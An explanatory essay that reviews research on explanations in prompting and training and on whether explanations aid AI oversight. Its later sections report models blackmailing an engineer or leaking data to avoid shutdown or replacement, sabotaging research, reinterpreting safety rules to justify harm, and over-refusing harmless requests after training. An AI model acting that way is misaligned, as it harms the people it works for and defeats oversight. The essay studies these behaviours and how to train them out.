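The result from Cheng and colleagues overturns the advice to include worked solutions whenever a model has to do mathematics. It has little effect on the DeepMind finding from Lampinen and colleagues, because Cheng and colleagues compared worked examples with no examples. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether adding explanations to examples helps, and they put the explanations where the model could not use them as a pattern for its own working.

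### Explanations still help with some classification tasks

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original question because it compares examples with and without explanations. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral 7B on five classification tasks and GSM8K. Each prompt had six examples, chosen from questions the model had got wrong without help. The explanations came from people, the tested model or another model that had the right answer. The table gives average accuracy across the four models, with explanations by GPT-4o-mini.

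| Task | Examples only | Examples with explanations | No examples, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (ECQA) | 79.1% | 79.9% | 75.6% |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 72.4% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
| Detecting sarcasm | 58.7% | 80.1% | 75.2% |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1% | 90.0% | 80.6% |
| Judging causes | 61.9% | 65.0% | 64.8% |
| Maths (GSM8K) | 72.4% | 76.8% | 80.9% |

These explanations helped in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and classification task. The large gains were in sarcasm and logic. In mathematics, the explanations helped two of the four models and hurt the other two. The average there was highest when the models worked step by step without any examples. Human-written explanations, which were available for two tasks, did slightly better than GPT-4o-mini's on e-SNLI and worse on everyday knowledge.

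However, the explanations in these examples came before the answers, and the models generally wrote their own explanation before answering too. Models given plain examples had no such pattern to follow, so some of the gain probably comes from chain of thought. The last column of the table supports this, since working step by step without examples produced much of the improvement in sarcasm and logic.

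Dhaini and colleagues also paired examples with the wrong explanations, similar to the DeepMind control that used explanations of other items. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations, swapping them within a task lowered scores by 10.2 points on average, but the effect varied by task. In the logic task, a matched set of examples scored 73.2% without explanations, 92.6% with the right ones and about 74.5% with swapped ones, so nearly all of the benefit depended on the right explanation. In the sarcasm task, the figures were 61.4%, 79.2% and about 75.9%, so most of the benefit remained after the swap and can't have come from explaining the particular examples.

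Swapped explanations may hurt performance partly because they contradict the answers. In one of the logic prompts, an explanation ends with the conclusion that an expression is true, directly before an answer that marks it as false. This contradiction could make a model do worse even if it had learned nothing from the correct explanations. The swap test is therefore a harsher comparison than using a true but irrelevant sentence. For chains of thought, *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) found that the validity of the reasoning in the examples mattered little, provided that the reasoning was relevant to the question and its steps came in a sensible order.

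The finding about model size is the most dated. In Dhaini and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B gained an average of 12.9 points on the five classification tasks, more than the 9.6 points of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, although Mistral 7B gained only 6.6. A model no longer needs 280 billion parameters to benefit from a prompt with explanations. Wei, Tay and colleagues had already noted that better training data might let an ability emerge in smaller models, and Chinchilla, at 70 billion parameters, had used explanations successfully in the wand task. But since Dhaini and colleagues let models reason before answering, their results don't show that small models now benefit from explanations placed after the answer alone.

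### Writing a prompt now

With a current model, it makes sense to start with a clear instruction and no examples, and to let the model reason before it answers if the task needs working out. Examples are worth adding when the model misunderstands the task or gets the format wrong, but they can also lower performance. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, examples raised scores on a news task by an average of 24 points. In *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), they lowered performance in 12 of 21 model-task combinations, and one large model's score at classifying court case outcomes fell by 26 points.

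If a prompt needs examples, it is reasonable to add a short explanation of why each answer is right, particularly when the answer depends on a rule the model could not guess, such as an organisation's own definition of a complaint. The explanation has to fit its example and agree with the answer. Another model can draft it. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), adding explanations to examples improved performance further. Human-written explanations worked better than automatic ones when the prompt had one example, but automatic ones made it possible to use five examples, which worked best.

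Since the effects vary so much between tasks and models, the writer should test the prompt with and without explanations on a few dozen questions with known answers. Both versions should get the same amount of tuning, or the writer may mistake the benefit of extra tuning for a benefit of the explanations.

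## Can explanations help people oversee AI systems?

In *Tell me why!*, Lampinen and colleagues describe explanations as an especially natural and rich form of feedback that people can give. Saying why a choice was wrong may be easier than other kinds of supervision. They also hope that agents that learn to explain will behave in ways that are easier to interpret. But they tested neither idea, since software wrote the explanations and nobody used the agents' sentences to predict or check their behavior.

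Both ideas also depend on somebody having a good explanation to give. Lampinen and colleagues point out that deep learning is often most promising where people understand least, as in predicting protein structure. Some of these domains may have no simple explanation, and forcing a system to follow one could make it perform worse. Their method carries less of this risk, since the agent only has to predict the explanations and can base its actions on something else. Other domains may have a simple explanation that nobody has found. Lampinen and colleagues suggest training agents to explain many things that people do understand, in the hope that the skill carries over to these domains. If it did, people would need a way to check explanations they could not have produced themselves.

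### Giving a model reasons for good conduct

Developers of language models face a version of the confounding problem whenever they train a model on examples of good behavior, because many motives would produce the same examples. An assistant that refuses to blackmail someone may have learned that blackmail is wrong, or only that it should refuse in situations that look like the ones in training.

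In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published tests in which models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude. The researchers had Claude write many similar dilemmas, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant did not act unethically. The average rate of misconduct on three tests, for blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%.

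Next, they generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, and removed the instruction before training. The best instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI, oppose deception, operate transparently and leave final decisions to people. The assistant still declined in every example, but it was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large cut it to about 1%.

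In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant. In one conversation, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should act without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a number, explains why the grid's operators and perhaps its regulators should decide, and suggests questions for them to work through. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas faced by the assistant. The resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment, so it had probably learned more than how to pass the three tests.

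Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their results fit this, but the assistant may also have acted better in the better responses, because the extra instruction asked for transparency and deference to people. For instance, it may have documented a problem and raised it through the proper channels instead of just declining.

The way Kutasov and colleagues produced the advice raises the same difficulty. Claude drafted each response with an instruction to follow its constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should behave. It then rewrote the draft with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the rewriting was skipped, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The drafts presumably gave reasons too, so including some reasons was not enough to reach the lower rate. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it could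 also have changed the advice, its tone or its thoroughness. A cleaner test would compare two sets of responses that recommend the same actions in the same tone. One set would give the reasons, and the other would replace them with true but irrelevant remarks of the same length, like the controls in the 2022 prompting study.

### The same examples, two different lessons

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) start from the premise that examples of good behaviour don't fully specify what a model should learn from them. A model spec is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. Li and colleagues generate many documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. They train the model on these documents in an intermediate stage, called midtraining, after its initial training on ordinary text but before it sees any examples of the desired behaviour.

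Their simplest experiment closely parallels the confounding experiment in *Tell me why!*. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed an assistant's cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expresses those preferences. The different documents led the first copy to favour cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second to take more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions.

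Li and colleagues then tested the method on a more serious problem. In each test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The spec explained, among other things, why fear of termination can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The examples of good conduct were only short conversations, with no emails or tools. The table gives average rates of misconduct.

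| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples came close to this on their own. But when Li and colleagues increased the number of examples to as many as 80,000, those with written reasoning caught up on Qwen3-32B. The documents may therefore matter less to a developer with plenty of good examples.

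To better isolate the effect of reasons, they also compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added the reasons for each rule, and one added more detailed subrules to match the length of the version with reasons. The amount of training text was the same for all three. Reasons and subrules both reduced misconduct, so at least some of the benefit may come from spelling out what the developer wants, even without saying why. Reasons had a clearer advantage against one failure, in which the model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

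Results from other laboratories are mixed. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, from June 2026, describes a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. Training on example conversations improved the model's results on all four safety tests, and training on documents improved them on most. But the team spent weeks getting the documents to work, and early versions of the model could name the desired traits without reliably showing them in conversation.

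OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a less successful experiment with a model similar to the company's o4-mini. OpenAI trained the model on stories and articles about AI systems that choose well, including why they reject the alternative. After further training on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, the model did no better on tests of agents than one trained on stories about AI systems that choose badly. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' result, because OpenAI used a different kind of document and left out the usual safety training.

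### A motive that a few examples can undo

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when some of the later examples conflict with the documents. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk might follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the least work, or choose the cheapest crew. The team trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and another on documents about clerks who seek profit. Both copies then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice.

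When the motives later conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This agrees with the cheese experiment. But when the team replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the figures dropped to 13% and 46%. Most conditions had only one training run, and the task is simple and artificial, but real training data will often contain a few examples that favour the wrong motive. In the confounding experiment with agents, reward never contradicted the feature named in the explanations, so we don't know whether a few counterexamples would have undone the explanations' effect there too.

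After the 164 counterexamples, the first copy still knew the charter, and in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before. Someone who had only talked to it would have missed the change. In a related experiment, a Gemma model that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. It is unclear whether the model forgot some of the rules or ignored them.

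### Does a model's explanation show how it decided?

A model's account of its own decisions has to be faithful if people are to rely on it. People can watch for trouble by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models are becoming harder to monitor this way.

The 2022 prompting study cannot show whether models explain themselves faithfully, because the researchers scored only the models' answers. A model could benefit from someone else's explanation without being able to explain its own decisions accurately.

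Checking whether a model's explanation is true doesn't show whether it is faithful either. Some of the false explanations that Ye and Durrett collected may have been faithful, if the model had misread the passage.

Researchers often use a more practical test by asking whether an explanation helps someone else predict what the model will do. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that says it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". This would be a silly policy, but if the statement were accurate, an auditor could use it to see exactly where the model was too strict or too lenient. This test is weaker than full faithfulness, because a rule can predict a model's choices even if the model doesn't use that rule to make them.

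### Training a model to describe itself

Pres and colleagues got a response from Llama 3.1 8B stating that it would not respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination. But when they asked it for an argument that people should ignore non-Western thinkers, it generated one. Ordinary training does little to prevent this inconsistency because it usually scores each response separately.

Self-CTRL compares the two responses. The model describes how it handles a type of request and, in a separate context, responds to an actual request of that type. A judge scores how well the description and the behaviour agree, and reinforcement learning raises the expected score:

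objective = average of φ(description, behaviour)

Here φ is the judge's score. The team can adjust the descriptions to fit what the model already does, the behaviour to fit what the model says, or both.

Pres and colleagues first used a task in which they could calculate φ exactly. A model learned to imitate flips of 100 biased coins, but for 50 of them it never saw the probability of heads stated. Training on its own flips for 40 of those 50 coins made its statements about the other ten more accurate. R², which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average, rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had seen the true probabilities of the 40 coins did about as well.

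For safety-related requests, the judge was a panel of language models with different ethical outlooks. To test the descriptions, the team had Gemini predict whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the description. They measured the benefit as:

gain = (accuracy with description − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means the description removed all of Gemini's errors, and a negative gain means it made the predictions worse. Adjusting the descriptions raised the gain from −0.09 to 0.81. In another test, Gemini used the descriptions to write new requests that the model should refuse. The original model refused 36% of them, and the trained model refused 92%.

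Adjusting the behaviour instead made the model safer but no easier to predict. Attempts to get harmful responses succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 15%, while the gain from the descriptions was −0.29. The model also refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Adjusting the descriptions is therefore more useful for oversight, because it lets people learn what the model does even when they would not approve of it.

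The method can also reward empty descriptions. In early attempts, the description was often that the model followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which fits almost any behaviour. To counter this, Pres and colleagues asked for specific conditions and chose judges who would disagree about a vague rule. They did not test the descriptions on adversarial requests, and they expect the method to miss rare behaviours, which may be the ones an auditor most wants to find.

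### Do explanations keep up when the model changes?

An accurate description of a model may go out of date as soon as a developer trains the model further. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this using questions such as a multiple-choice item with the line "Hint: A". They asked the model how its answer would change without the hint, then removed the hint to check its prediction. Before it was trained to describe such changes, Qwen3-8B did so correctly only 14% to 18% of the time across three tasks, even with examples in the prompt.

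Guo and colleagues trained the model on correct accounts of its original behaviour. They also added a penalty for drifting away from that behaviour:

total loss = explanation loss + λ × behavioural drift

Even with the penalty, whose strength is set by the weight λ, the model's behaviour changed somewhat, so some of the accounts it had trained on were no longer true of it. On test questions where the old and new behaviour called for different accounts, the model's account fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the model described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

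The team also taught the model to answer nonsense questions, without giving it explanations of those answers. The model correctly described the effect of hints on 90.5% of these questions. This suggests that a developer may not need to write new explanations after every change to a model.

Guo and colleagues also copied the model's internal values from one question to another and measured how this shifted both the answer and the explanation. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. The model therefore seems to use some of the same calculations to answer and to explain, which brings the evidence closer to faithfulness in the full sense.

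This is still a narrow skill. The researchers chose the cue, such as the hint, and the model only had to say in a fixed form what would happen without it. An overseer usually doesn't know which part of a prompt to ask about. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that we don't know whether such explanations would stay faithful in a model that had learned to deceive. They recommend checking that a model's explanations are causally tied to its behaviour before treating them as evidence of how it decides.
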